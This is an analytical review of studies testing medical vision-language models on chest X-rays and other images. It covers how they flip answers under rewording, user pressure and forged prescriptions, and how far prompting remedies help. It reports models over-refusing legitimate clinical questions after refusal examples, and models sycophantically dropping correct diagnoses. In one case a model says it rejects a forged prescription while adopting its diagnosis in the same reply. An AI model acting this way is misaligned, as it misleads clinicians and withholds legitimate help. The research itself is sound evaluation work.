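PSF-Med, a benchmark that Sadanandan and Behzadan built to test rewording, has 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays. The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and VinDr-CXR (from hospitals in Hanoi). GPT-4 wrote five or six rewordings of each question, and GPT-5-mini kept only those that would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. That left 92,856 rewordings, or about 3.5 per question.

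The table gives the share of rewordings that changed the answer, for models as their developers released them. LLaVA-Rad, CheXOne and RadFM are other open radiology models.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 11.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | not meaningful | 12.4% |
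| CheXOne | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 27.0% | not reported |

LLaVA-Rad has no usable PadChest figure because it was heavily biased toward answering yes on that dataset. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two small commercial models on MIMIC-CXR questions and found flip rates of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates aren't comparable with the others, since they come from the 500 hardest questions, which the researchers chose because many models had flipped on them.

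Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6% to 8% of answers, while changing the phrasing used to ask whether a finding is present, for example from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", changed 25% to 35%. MedGemma-4B tended to answer yes to casual questions such as "Can you see cardiomegaly?" and no to formal questions about whether there was evidence of it. A doctor wouldn't expect this difference in wording to reverse the reading, although asking for "evidence" may set a slightly higher standard.

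Some flips may be reasonable, though. One of the example pairs replaces "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung", and another replaces "atelectasis" with "lung collapse". Pneumothorax is air outside the lung and atelectasis is airless lung tissue, but the everyday phrase can refer to either. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rechecked 500 pairs, its judgments differed from GPT-5-mini's on 8.4% of them, more than MedGemma-4B's flip rate on MIMIC-CXR. Imperfect rewordings could therefore account for much of the lowest flip rates, but could hardly explain RadFM's 36.8%.

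### What a flip rate counts

The rates in the table are per pair, meaning that each rewording counts separately. Sadanandan and Behzadan also use a definition under which a question counts as flipped if any of its rewordings changes the answer. If each rewording flips the answer independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ rewordings does so is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In one analysis, MedGemma-4B flipped its answer on 4.8% of question-rewording pairs from MIMIC-CXR. If flips were independent, 13.7% of questions with three rewordings and 21.8% of questions with five would flip at least once. The measured rates were slightly lower, at 12.4% and 18.2%, because flips tend to cluster on the same questions. Adding rewordings to a benchmark can therefore make the same model look less stable.

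How flips are counted doesn't explain every difference within PSF-Med. A supplementary analysis counts a question if any rewording flips it, and gives MedGemma-27B a flip rate of 8.1% on MIMIC-CXR. That is lower than the model's per-pair rate of 10.6% in the main results, which shouldn't happen on the same data, so the two figures probably come from different sets of questions. MedGemma-4B flips less often than the 27B model in the main results (6.7% against 10.6%) but more often in the supplementary ones (15.6% against 8.1%), so PSF-Med doesn't settle which of the two is more consistent.

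On questions about whether a finding was present, the larger model flipped its answers less often than MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%), but it also seemed to rely less on the image. It kept 85.0% of these answers when a blank image replaced the X-ray, compared with 66.4% for MedGemma-4B. The larger model was still slightly more accurate on the questions with verified labels (74.8% against 71.2%), so accuracy wouldn't have exposed the problem.

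### Agreement across prompt styles

Restrepo and colleagues reworded the whole instruction rather than just the question. They wrote four prompts that asked for the same normal-or-abnormal decision in different clinical documentation styles, then measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P}-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the share of prompt pairs that give the same answer for a case, averaged over cases, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the model uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no more than expected by chance.

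| Model | Kappa in the swap test | Kappa with old reports added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0.802 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.762 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 0.753 | 0.947 |
| MedGemma | 0.654 | 0.671 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.551 | 0.276 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.391 | 0.232 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.046 | 0.240 |

The two experiments used different prompt templates, so Restrepo and colleagues advise against comparing the columns directly. We can convert kappa to a flip rate if we assume that a model says "abnormal" half the time. GPT-5's kappa of 0.753 then means that two prompts disagree on about 12% of cases. MedGemma 1.5's kappa of 0.420 in the swap test would mean disagreement on 29%. MedGemma 1.5 was less consistent than the first MedGemma both in this test and on the MIMIC-CXR part of PSF-Med, so the upgrade doesn't seem to have made the model more consistent on that hospital's X-rays.

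Without the half-and-half assumption, low kappas are hard to interpret. If a model answers "abnormal" 95% of the time, chance agreement is already 90.5%, so prompts that agree on 91% of cases give a kappa of only 0.05. Janus-Pro's 0.046 could therefore mean that its answers depend almost randomly on the prompt, or that it nearly always gives the same answer. High kappas can also be misleading. Qwen2-VL was the most consistent model in the swap test, but it scored at chance when given only the X-ray. Its answers were probably stable because the clinical text determined them, regardless of the instruction's style.

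### A user who asserts the wrong answer

Tests of sycophancy add a person's opinion to the question. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 2,122 medical images, each with a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis. In its 90 prompts, a patient, a medical student or a physician favors a wrong option. The prompts cover nine kinds of bias, including a patient quoting the internet, a student citing a professor and a physician relying on long experience.

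Their main measure, the sycophancy rate, is the share of all answers that match the user's wrong option. It includes cases where the model would have chosen that option anyway, so it needs a second figure beside it, the answer-change rate, which is the share of answers that differ from the model's answer to the neutral question. These are the results before Yuan and colleagues tried any remedy:

| Model | Correct on neutral question | Matches user's wrong option | Changes its answer |
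|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 48.1% | 38.5% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7% | 46.0% | 37.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.5% | 55.4% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.4% | 58.4% | 49.9% |
| MedDr | 52.5% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 32.8% | 98.8% | 70.7% |

LLaVA-Med's answer matched the user's wrong option 98.8% of the time, but the model changed its answer only 70.7% of the time. In at least 28% of cases, it had already picked that option before the user suggested it, so the user didn't cause those errors.

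The answer-change rate isn't ideal either, because it includes switches from one wrong option to another. A hospital would want to know how many correct answers the model changes to wrong ones, and the published averages only set limits on that number. GPT-4.1 matched the wrong option 59.2% of the time under pressure, so it could have been right at most 40.8% of the time, down from 66.3%. It therefore changed at least 38% of its correct answers, and its answer-change rate puts the upper limit at 76%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the range is 5% to 66%, which is too wide to be useful.

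The rates also overstate how much sycophancy an ordinary user would cause, because Yuan and colleagues kept only prompts that had induced it in preliminary trials. They conclude that models are especially vulnerable to claims of authority, but results from the stronger commercial models don't fully support this. GPT-4.1, for example, agreed less often with an overconfident physician (50.3%) than with a patient citing online information (63.4%). Each kind of bias had its own ten prompts, so differences in wording could explain part of the gap.

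Questioning a model's answer can do harm even when the user doesn't suggest another one. When Yuan and colleagues challenged answers this way, many models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some of what looks like agreement with a user may be a tendency to change any answer that someone questions.

### Are medical models more sycophantic?

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) chose a better measure in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*. Their sycophancy rate is a negative flip rate, so it leaves out answers that were wrong before the user applied pressure. Their 4,995 questions came from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, which covers pathology images. The seven kinds of pressure included correction by an expert, an appeal to what everyone else thinks, and emotional distress.

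Across 16 models, the average rate was 55.2%. Commercial models averaged 43.6%, general open models 53.3% and medical specialist models 70.5%. The highest reported rate was 86.9%, for the dental model DentoBot under pressure from social consensus. Xu and colleagues call the higher rate among specialist models a specialization paradox and argue that medical training without enough attention to social pressure teaches models to defer to authoritative text.

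The way the benchmark was built is a reason to be careful with that explanation. Xu and colleagues first ran representative models and kept only questions on which pressure had already changed a correct answer. This selection guarantees high rates, so the 55.2% does not estimate how often sycophancy occurs on ordinary questions. It may also distort comparisons between models, since a model used to select the questions will tend to do badly on them.

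The three commercial models and four medical ones also differ in more than medical training. The medical models were less accurate to begin with, so more of the correct answers they abandoned may have been lucky guesses. A better test would compare a medical model with the general model it came from, such as MedGemma with Gemma 3. Both are among the 16 models, but the group averages don't isolate that comparison.

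EchoBench gives only mixed support to the idea that medical training makes models more sycophantic. LLaVA-Med did far worse than the general LLaVA-1.5, but Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor results of such models mainly to a failure to follow instructions. A model that can't follow the instructions might just copy the only option recommended in its prompt. MedDr averaged 75.1% in Xu and colleagues' tests, but in EchoBench it matched the user about as often as GPT-4.1 did. Medical training clearly doesn't protect a model from sycophancy, but the evidence that it causes sycophancy is weaker.

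Xu and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the models' attention. They divided the input into image tokens and "social" tokens, meaning the words that apply pressure, and calculated the average attention each social token received:

$$\alpha_S^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\sum_i A_{ij}^{\ell}$$

$A_{ij}^{\ell}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $S$ is the set of social tokens. Averaged over layers and kinds of pressure, this figure rose from 0.045 to 0.076 when the user applied pressure. The effect was largest in layers 10 to 25. Xu and colleagues describe this as the text hijacking attention from the image.

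But a prompt without pressure has no social tokens, so it isn't clear what the 0.045 refers to. A model would also have to attend to a new sentence to reject it, so higher attention doesn't show that the sentence caused the change. Finally, the analysis covered representative open models, including LLaVA and Qwen, but not the specialist medical models, so it can't explain why the specialist models did worse.

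### A forged prescription

In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues tested how a forged document affects four open models' answers to 400 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD. After each correct answer, a scripted user asserted the opposite for up to ten messages, stopping as soon as the model changed its answer. In one script, the user simply insisted. In another, the user cited a neighbor, a nurse and then their own doctor, and in a third, radiologists and hospital boards. In half the conversations, the user also attached an image of a fabricated prescription whose "Diagnosis" field contained the wrong answer.

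The models abandoned 5,195 of 6,488 correct answers, or 80.1%. That headline figure combines conversations with and without the prescription. Separating them gives 79.4% with words alone and 80.7% with the document, so on average the forgery made almost no difference. The average hides large effects in opposite directions:

| Model | Gave in, words alone | Gave in, with prescription | Rejected the prescription at first, then gave in |
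|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.6% | 93.1% | 1 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.3% | 87.6% | 296 of 385 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 45.8% | 56 of 513 |
| MedGemma-4B | 99.3% | 99.9% | 9 of 9 |

The effects were even larger within single scripts. Adding the prescription raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's flip rate from 45.9% to 89.6% when the user merely insisted, but the same kind of document lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 77.7% to 50.9% when the user cited specialists. MedGemma-4B flipped so often without the prescription that the test couldn't detect any further harm.

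The last column of the table counts conversations in which a model dismissed the prescription as evidence while keeping its correct answer. Across the four models, 40% of these conversations still ended in the wrong answer. Sometimes a model dismissed the prescription and switched to the wrong answer in the same reply. For example, after correctly seeing two kidneys on a CT scan, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that the prescription didn't change what the scan showed, but still changed its answer to "No". A doctor reading only the explanation would think the model had kept its correct answer.

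Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-VL-8B improved because the suspicious document made it re-examine the image. Alternatively, the model might just reverse its answer when challenged, and do so less often when a document is present. The paper has some evidence on this from cases where the model first answered incorrectly and the scripted user supported that answer. Qwen3-VL-8B still switched to the correct answer in 47% of these cases with words alone and 70% with the prescription.

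The 47% looks partly like a reflex, since the scripts open with a question about whether the model is sure, even when the user agrees with it. But the prescription made the model change wrong answers more often and correct answers less often. A general change in willingness to switch would have moved both rates in the same direction, so Ahmed and colleagues' explanation seems better for this model.

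The test was artificial in ways that could have raised or lowered the rates. The prescription had placeholder names and would be easy to spot as a fake, so a realistic forgery might mislead more models. But the instructions required a yes or no answer every time and didn't allow the models to decline, so they couldn't suggest that a radiologist take another look. The user's messages also mentioned the prescription, so the test measured the combined effect of the image and the text.

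The background instructions also changed the results. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the experiment with an added statement that all documents were synthetic and no real patient was involved. With words alone and the specialist script, this lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's flip rate from 77.8% to 47.3% but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 91.1% to 98.1%. Two evaluators using the same questions and pressure could therefore disagree about how safe a model is.

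Developers have since replaced many of the models in these pressure tests, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in EchoBench, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus in the study by Xu and colleagues. The prescription study is recent, but it covers only open models with up to 8 billion weights and uses the original MedGemma-4B rather than its later release. Its newest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave up 54% of its correct answers overall, compared with 79% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The lower rate is encouraging, but one pair of models doesn't establish a trend, and these results don't show how the latest commercial models respond to a persistent user.

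### Deference to a person, or to any text?

A model that adopts a user's claim may be deferring to the user or treating any statement in its prompt as evidence. Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tried to separate the two. They had LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B explain their answers to VQA-RAD questions, then used another AI model to change one clinical detail in each explanation, such as whether a finding was present. They then gave the altered text back to the model with the image, varying only the stated source of the text. The table shows how often the answer changed when the altered text implied a different answer.

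| Stated source of the same text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence", no person named | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| Senior radiologist | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| Medical student | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| The model's own earlier finding | 18.4% | 45.9% |

Rewording the explanation without changing its clinical content changed only 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's, so the altered detail caused most of the answer changes. The speaker's rank had little influence. A student's note affected MedGemma slightly less than a senior radiologist's, and there was no clear difference for LLaVA-Med. An explicit instruction to trust the text raised MedGemma's rate by 9 points but had no clear effect on LLaVA-Med.

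The location of the altered explanation affected LLaVA-Med more than MedGemma. When Bhowal and colleagues inserted the explanation as though the model had just written it, LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer 73.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% when they presented the same text as outside evidence. For MedGemma, the figures were 61.6% and 55.9%.

On this reading, much of what is counted as sycophancy in benchmarks is text dominance where the text comes from a user. This fits the swap test, where models followed a report that no user had vouched for. It also fits a result from the same experiments, in which MedGemma's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.8% when it was given back its own unaltered explanation as evidence, although the text contained nothing new and nobody was disagreeing with it.

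The experiment doesn't rule out social pressure as a separate cause. Calling a note "evidence" is a kind of endorsement, and a single labelled note applies less pressure than a user who keeps arguing. The rates also count changes to answers that were wrong at first, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the prescription study. When the user in that study relied on words alone, MedGemma abandoned 74% of its correct answers after the first message and nearly all by the third.

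Like a low flip rate, a low sycophancy score could mislead. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, 2026) reports a trade-off between visual grounding and sycophancy after a single challenge, according to Ahmed and colleagues. If that trade-off holds widely, choosing the least sycophantic model could mean choosing one that uses the image less.

The choice of remedy depends on whether the cause is deference to the speaker or text dominance. MedGemma followed unattributed evidence as often as a senior radiologist's note, so removing the speaker's credentials from its prompt would probably help little if the false claim remained.

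## How far prompting alone can correct these failures

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to apply for text dominance and sycophancy, because it needs no training and works on closed models. The best evidence that it helps comes from EchoBench, where users push a wrong diagnosis. Yuan and colleagues added two short examples to the prompt and cut GPT-4.1's agreement with the user from 59.15% to 33.72%. All 24 models improved at least slightly. The strongest counterevidence is the swap test, in which Restrepo and colleagues told their models to prioritize the image over the report and found no meaningful difference, even for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

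### What would count as success

None of these studies defines how well a prompt would have to work before a hospital could rely on it alone. One reasonable standard is that a misleading claim should make the prompted model lose about as few correct answers as a harmless rewording does. Rewording changed 7% to 13% of MedGemma-4B's answers in Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests, so the limit would be roughly 10%. The prompt should also protect against kinds of pressure its author didn't anticipate, and the model should still answer legitimate questions.

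The prompt must also let the model use accurate text. When Park and Park outlined the lesion, FundusExpert got 75% of cases right with no added sentence, 85% with a true one and 46% with a false one. A prompt that made the model ignore the sentence would bring the last two figures to 75%. Accuracy would rise by 29 points with false sentences and fall by 10 with true ones, so overall accuracy would improve only if more than 26% (10/39) of the sentences were false.

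The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro in the swap test gives 23%. The text in that test may have contained the answer, so ignoring ordinary notes would probably do less harm. A quarter of a hospital's reports are unlikely to be wrong or belong to another patient. Making the model trust all text less would therefore usually do harm, so a good prompt has to help it tell reliable text from unreliable text.

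### Why an instruction can fail

An instruction enters the model in the same sequence of tokens as the report or the user's claim. It works only to the extent that the model has been trained to follow instructions, and any misleading sentence in the report or claim stays in the context however strongly the instruction is worded.

Barua and colleagues' formula, $s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$, helps show the limits of prompting. The model follows the text when $s$ is positive. An instruction to trust the image might lower the weight on text, $\beta_T$, or raise the weight on the image, $\beta_V$, but it doesn't make the visual evidence, $e_V$, any clearer. Suppose both weights are 1, the model has no prior preference ($\pi_0 = 0$), a report of "no effusion" contributes 4, and a faint shadow contributes −1. Then $s = 3$ and the model follows the report. If the instruction halves the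 weight on text, $s$ falls to 1 and the model still does. The instruction would have to cut that weight below 0.25 to change the answer.

Even if an instruction removed the text's influence completely, the model would also be limited to how well it does from the image alone. In the swap test, the image-only score was 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.50, or chance, for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5.

### Telling the model to put the image first

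Restrepo and colleagues found that instructing models to put the image first left performance in line with the neutral prompt, both when they swapped the text and when they swapped the X-ray. With another patient's text, GPT-5 scored 0.18, and it should have scored about 0.67 if it had fully obeyed the instruction. Gemini 3 Pro also had about 50 points to gain, while the weaker models had less. All the models had to answer yes or no, so the experiment tests the instruction alone and doesn't show what would happen if a model first wrote down what it saw.

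Yuan and colleagues tried a similar instruction, which they call negative prompting. They told the model to rely on the image and established medical knowledge, and never to accept a user's claim without checking it against both. They also tried showing the model an example of blind agreement as a mistake to avoid, and then pairing such an example with one of independent reasoning. The table gives the share of answers that matched the user's wrong option.

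| Model | No remedy | Instruction | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 35.4% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 32.2% | 29.9% | 28.5% |
| Grok-2-Vision | 90.0% | 61.9% | 60.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.5% | 35.4% | 34.8% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.4% | 54.8% | 53.9% | 51.7% |
| MedDr | 58.5% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
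| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 98.8% | 97.8% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Average of all 24 | 73.7% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 62.8% |

The instruction accounts for about 70% of the average reduction seen with two examples. With two examples, the rate fell by an average of 19 points for the eight commercial models, 8 points for the twelve general open models and 4 points for the four medical ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the stronger models benefited more because they follow instructions better and know more medicine.

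These figures understate the gain for GPT-4.1, because no remedy for sycophancy can fix the cases where the model would have picked the user's wrong option without pressure. GPT-4.1 changed its answer under pressure in 50.6% of cases, so pressure can have caused at most 50.6 of the 59.2 points. The two examples removed 25.4 points, at least half of what pressure caused. LLaVA-Med was wrong on 67% of neutral questions, so pressure must have caused at least 31 points of its 98.8%. The examples removed 2.6 points, at most about 8% of what pressure caused.

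An instruction worked in EchoBench but not in the swap test. The results don't conflict for weak models, since LLaVA-1.5 hardly responded in either test, with a fall of 0.6 points in EchoBench. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro should follow instructions at least as well as GPT-4.1 does, so the ability to follow instructions can't alone explain the difference. The kind of text is a likelier reason. "Don't accept the user's claim unchecked" picks out one sentence of opinion, which the model can ignore without losing useful evidence. A clinical report is normally good evidence, and it may state the finding outright. Neither study tested the same instruction on the same model with both kinds of text, so this remains a guess.

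In EchoBench, Yuan and colleagues report that the remedies didn't reduce accuracy on neutral questions, which is reassuring. But they tested the remedies only against users who were wrong. A prompt that taught GPT-4.1 to dismiss every user would score very well on this test and would also dismiss a physician who was right. The match rate also doesn't show whether the other answers were correct, and some may have moved from the user's wrong option to a different wrong option.

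### Asking for a description before the answer

If a model fails because it answers before it has properly used the image, a natural fix is to make it describe the image first. Park and Park tried this with FundusExpert, using chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps. They kept the lesion outline and the false sentence, and added an instruction to describe the visible lesions step by step before answering.

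Accuracy fell from 46% to 36%. Correct hemorrhage answers fell from 13 of 50 to 4, and correct drusen answers from 33 to 32. The loss of 10 correct answers is statistically significant only if no more than about 20 answers switched between correct and incorrect, and that number can't be worked out from the published totals.

Park and Park think the model probably described whatever the false sentence claimed. That's plausible, but they can't establish it because they tested the step-by-step instruction only with false sentences. The instruction may make this model worse at recognising hemorrhages even without a false claim. The question also limited the model's answer to one of two words, which is hard to reconcile with a request for a description, and a model with 1 billion weights may handle that combination badly. The result is a good reason not to assume that step-by-step prompting helps,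 but it's weak evidence that such prompting generally makes text dominance worse.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on 16 models and developed a more elaborate version called VIPER (Visual Information Purification for Evidence-based Responses). It has two stages, both written by the model in a single reply:

1. The model acts as a content filter. It restates only the objective medical content of the case, such as image features and measurements, and leaves out criticism, emotional appeals and claims about what other people think.
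2. The model acts as a medical expert. It cites the visual findings from the first stage and then chooses an answer.

The idea is that models tend to pay more attention to text they have just written, so a clean summary placed right before the answer should outweigh the user's earlier pressure. Xu and colleagues call this an attention firewall, but nothing gets blocked. They write the final answer as

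$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y P(y \mid v, t, p_1, \tilde{t}, p_2)$$

where $v$ is the image, $t$ the original text with its pressure, $p_1$ and $p_2$ the instructions for the two stages, and $\tilde{t}$ the summary. The original text $t$ is still there in the second stage. It's also there in the first, so the model can copy the user's false claim into its list of "objective" findings. That would be a serious failure, because models can be very loyal to their own writing. LLaVA-Med adopted an altered finding 73.5% of the time when Bhowal and colleagues inserted it as though the model had just written it.

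Xu and colleagues compared VIPER with three simpler prompts: role-playing (telling the model to act as a confident expert), standard chain of thought, and visual cues (reminding the model to focus on the image). To measure the resistance rate, they took the questions on which a model had abandoned a correct answer under pressure, repeated them with each protective prompt, and counted how often the model kept the correct answer.

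| Model | Role-playing | Chain of thought | Visual cues | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.0% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| Doubao-Vision | 22.7% | 24.4% | 13.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 27.4% | 33.5% | 69.4% |
| DentoBot (medical) | 21.2% | 27.1% | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 53.7% | 39.5% | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| MedDR (medical) | 57.8% | 55.8% | 55.8% | 34.7% |
| MedGemma (medical) | 25.9% | 17.0% | 22.8% | 44.2% |
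| Gemma 3 1B | 49.5% | 34.6% | 29.7% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.5% | 27.9% | 31.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.5% | 13.8% | 17.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 18.5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 20.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 17.5% | 11.1% | 7.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26.1% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.8% | 26.7% | 27.0% | 94.7% |
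| Average | 35.8% | 24.5% | 24.9% | 40.6% |

The 94.7% reported in the abstract is for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The next best result is 69.4%, and half the models are below 37%. VIPER came first on 12 of the 16 models, so its advantage appears real, but it is small. Its average lead over a one-sentence role-playing prompt is 4.8 points, or 3.5 without Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

On average, VIPER did no better than role-playing on the four medical models, recovering 36.9% of the lost answers compared with 39.7%. On MedDR, VIPER was the worst of the four prompts. Xu and colleagues think the filter itself fails in such models, leaving out visual features that conflict with what the user says.

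MedDR's other three results also suggest a problem with the resistance rate itself. Role-playing, chain of thought and visual cues are quite different prompts, yet they recovered similar shares of the lost answers (57.8%, 55.8% and 55.8%). Perhaps almost any change to the prompt would have recovered about half of them, because this model's answers are unstable. The resistance rate starts from answers that a model has just got wrong, so random changes can only look like improvement. Testing an irrelevant instruction of the same length would have shown how much of each figure is noise. The rate also leaves out answers that stayed correct under pressure, and a new prompt could make some of those wrong.

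If we assume that it ruined none, we can estimate what remains. Pressure overturned 55.2% of correct answers on average. If VIPER recovers 40.6% of those, about 33% of correct answers are still lost, more than three times the 10% bar. For MedDR the remainder would be about 49% with VIPER and 32% with role-playing. Qwen2.5-VL-32B clears the bar easily on the same assumption, since no more than 5.3% of its correct answers would still be lost. But VIPER recovered only 24.9% for the 7-billion-weight version of the same model, so a developer can't expect a good result to carry over even within a family. (Because of how the benchmark was built, all these rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions.)

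VIPER was also weakest against correction by a supposed expert, which is where a hospital would most need it. It recovered only 20.3% of answers lost to such correction, compared with 55.0% of those lost to ethical and economic arguments. Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting at run time isn't enough.

Their attention measurements don't establish why VIPER works when it does. Average attention to the words applying pressure fell from 0.076 to 0.052 with VIPER, but it fell almost as far with chain of thought (0.054), which recovered the fewest answers. Role-playing reduced it least, to 0.057, and recovered the second most. If reduced attention to those words were the main cause, chain of thought should have recovered more answers than role-playing.

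### Examples that teach a model to refuse

Developers also put examples in a prompt to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as using a CT scan for insurance fraud. This is a separate problem from misreading an image, but it shows how a prompt that blocks harmful requests can also damage ordinary use. In *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2025) prompted two versions of LLaVA-Med with short examples of a harmful question followed by a refusal. Other language models wrote the examples, so doctors didn't need to write them. The test set had 660 medical images, each with harmful and legitimate questions.

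These are the results for the first version of LLaVA-Med:

| Refusal examples in the prompt | Harmful requests answered | Legitimate questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 22.8% |
| 8 | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| 16 | 32.6% | 6.3% |

With two examples, the model refused nearly a third of legitimate clinical questions. It did learn something about which requests were harmful, because it answered fewer of them than the roughly 51% it would have answered if it had reached the same level of over-refusal by refusing more questions at random. Using more examples reduced over-refusal, but beyond four the model began answering more harmful requests again. The later version, LLaVA-Med 1.5, refused under 5% of legitimate questions but still answered at least 42.6% of harmful ones.

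Xue and colleagues then mixed in examples of legitimate questions with helpful answers, and found that the order mattered a lot. The model refused the most requests, both harmful and legitimate, when the refusals came last. With the helpful answers last, it refused few legitimate questions but answered harmful ones nearly as often as with no examples. They recommend random order as a compromise. These results suggest that the model was partly imitating the most recent examples. The textbook sentences in the FundusExpert experiment similarly pulled answers toward whichever finding they described.

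The scoring was crude, counting a reply as a refusal if it contained words such as "sorry" or "illegal" and as an answer otherwise. Nobody checked whether the answers to legitimate questions were medically correct, so the 6.3% in the last row does not measure accuracy. The experiment gives no evidence that refusal examples would reduce text dominance.

### Telling the model that a document is fake

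The fairest warning would tell a model outright that a misleading document isn't genuine. Ahmed and colleagues came close to testing this by accident in their forged-prescription experiment. They told the models that all documents were synthetic, but only so that the models would not refuse to answer.

The addition to the instructions lowered the overall flip rate only from 80.1% to 76.1%, but it had large effects in both directions. Across 24 combinations of model, script and type of pressure, it significantly reduced the flip rate in six and raised it in three, all with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the user insisted and attached the prescription, that model's flip rate rose from 89.4% to 99.6%, even though the instructions now described the prescription as fake. When the user relied on words alone, citing a neighbor, a nurse and then a doctor, the same addition lowered the model's flip rate from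 73.9% to 49.3%. MedGemma-4B gave up at least 97% of its correct answers under every version of the instructions.

Qwen3-VL-8B benefited most from the disclosure, but its remaining failures are a little alarming. Without the disclosure, it gave in to users who attached a fake prescription in 398 replies and called the prescription fake in 6 of them. With the disclosure, it gave in 343 times and called the prescription fake in 172 of those replies. In half of its failures with the disclosure, the model repeated the warning but still adopted the forged diagnosis in the same reply.

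This wasn't a fair test of a protective prompt, because Ahmed and colleagues didn't design the sentence as a remedy, and it mixed two messages, that the documents were synthetic and that nothing was at stake. The second message might make a model more willing to agree. Still, the result shows that a developer can't predict from a sentence's wording whether it will help, and has to test it on the exact model and kind of pressure.

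### The same models across different tests

Part of the disagreement over prompting comes from comparing different models. GPT-4o appears in EchoBench, in the VIPER tests and in a study without images, so it allows a closer comparison. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reported the text-only study in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a condition that doesn't exist, and counted how often six language models elaborated on it. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes randomness from the output, gave no significant improvement.

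| Test of GPT-4o | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Share of the problem removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail, text only | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| User's wrong diagnosis (EchoBench, two examples) | 57.8% | 37.1% | At least 41% |
| Social pressure (VIPER) | Only lost answers counted | Only lost answers counted | 69% |

The EchoBench figure is a minimum for the same reason as GPT-4.1's. The results agree fairly well given how differently the three teams measured the problem. A well-chosen prompt removes about half of the problem, or somewhat more, for a capable commercial model. In the text-only result, much of the error remains after prompting even though there is no image to misread, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

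None of the three tests shows a prompt meeting the 10% bar. The text-only result is 23%. The EchoBench result can't be compared with the bar, because GPT-4o's remaining 37.1% could be nearly all ordinary error or mostly sycophancy. VIPER comes closest. If GPT-4o started at 43.6%, the average sycophancy rate for commercial models, it would still lose about 13% of its correct answers with VIPER. All three tests used GPT-4o, which is now old, and none checked whether the prompt also made it reject true statements. The newest commercial models in any of these experiments, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were in the swap test, where a prompt gave them no useful improvement.

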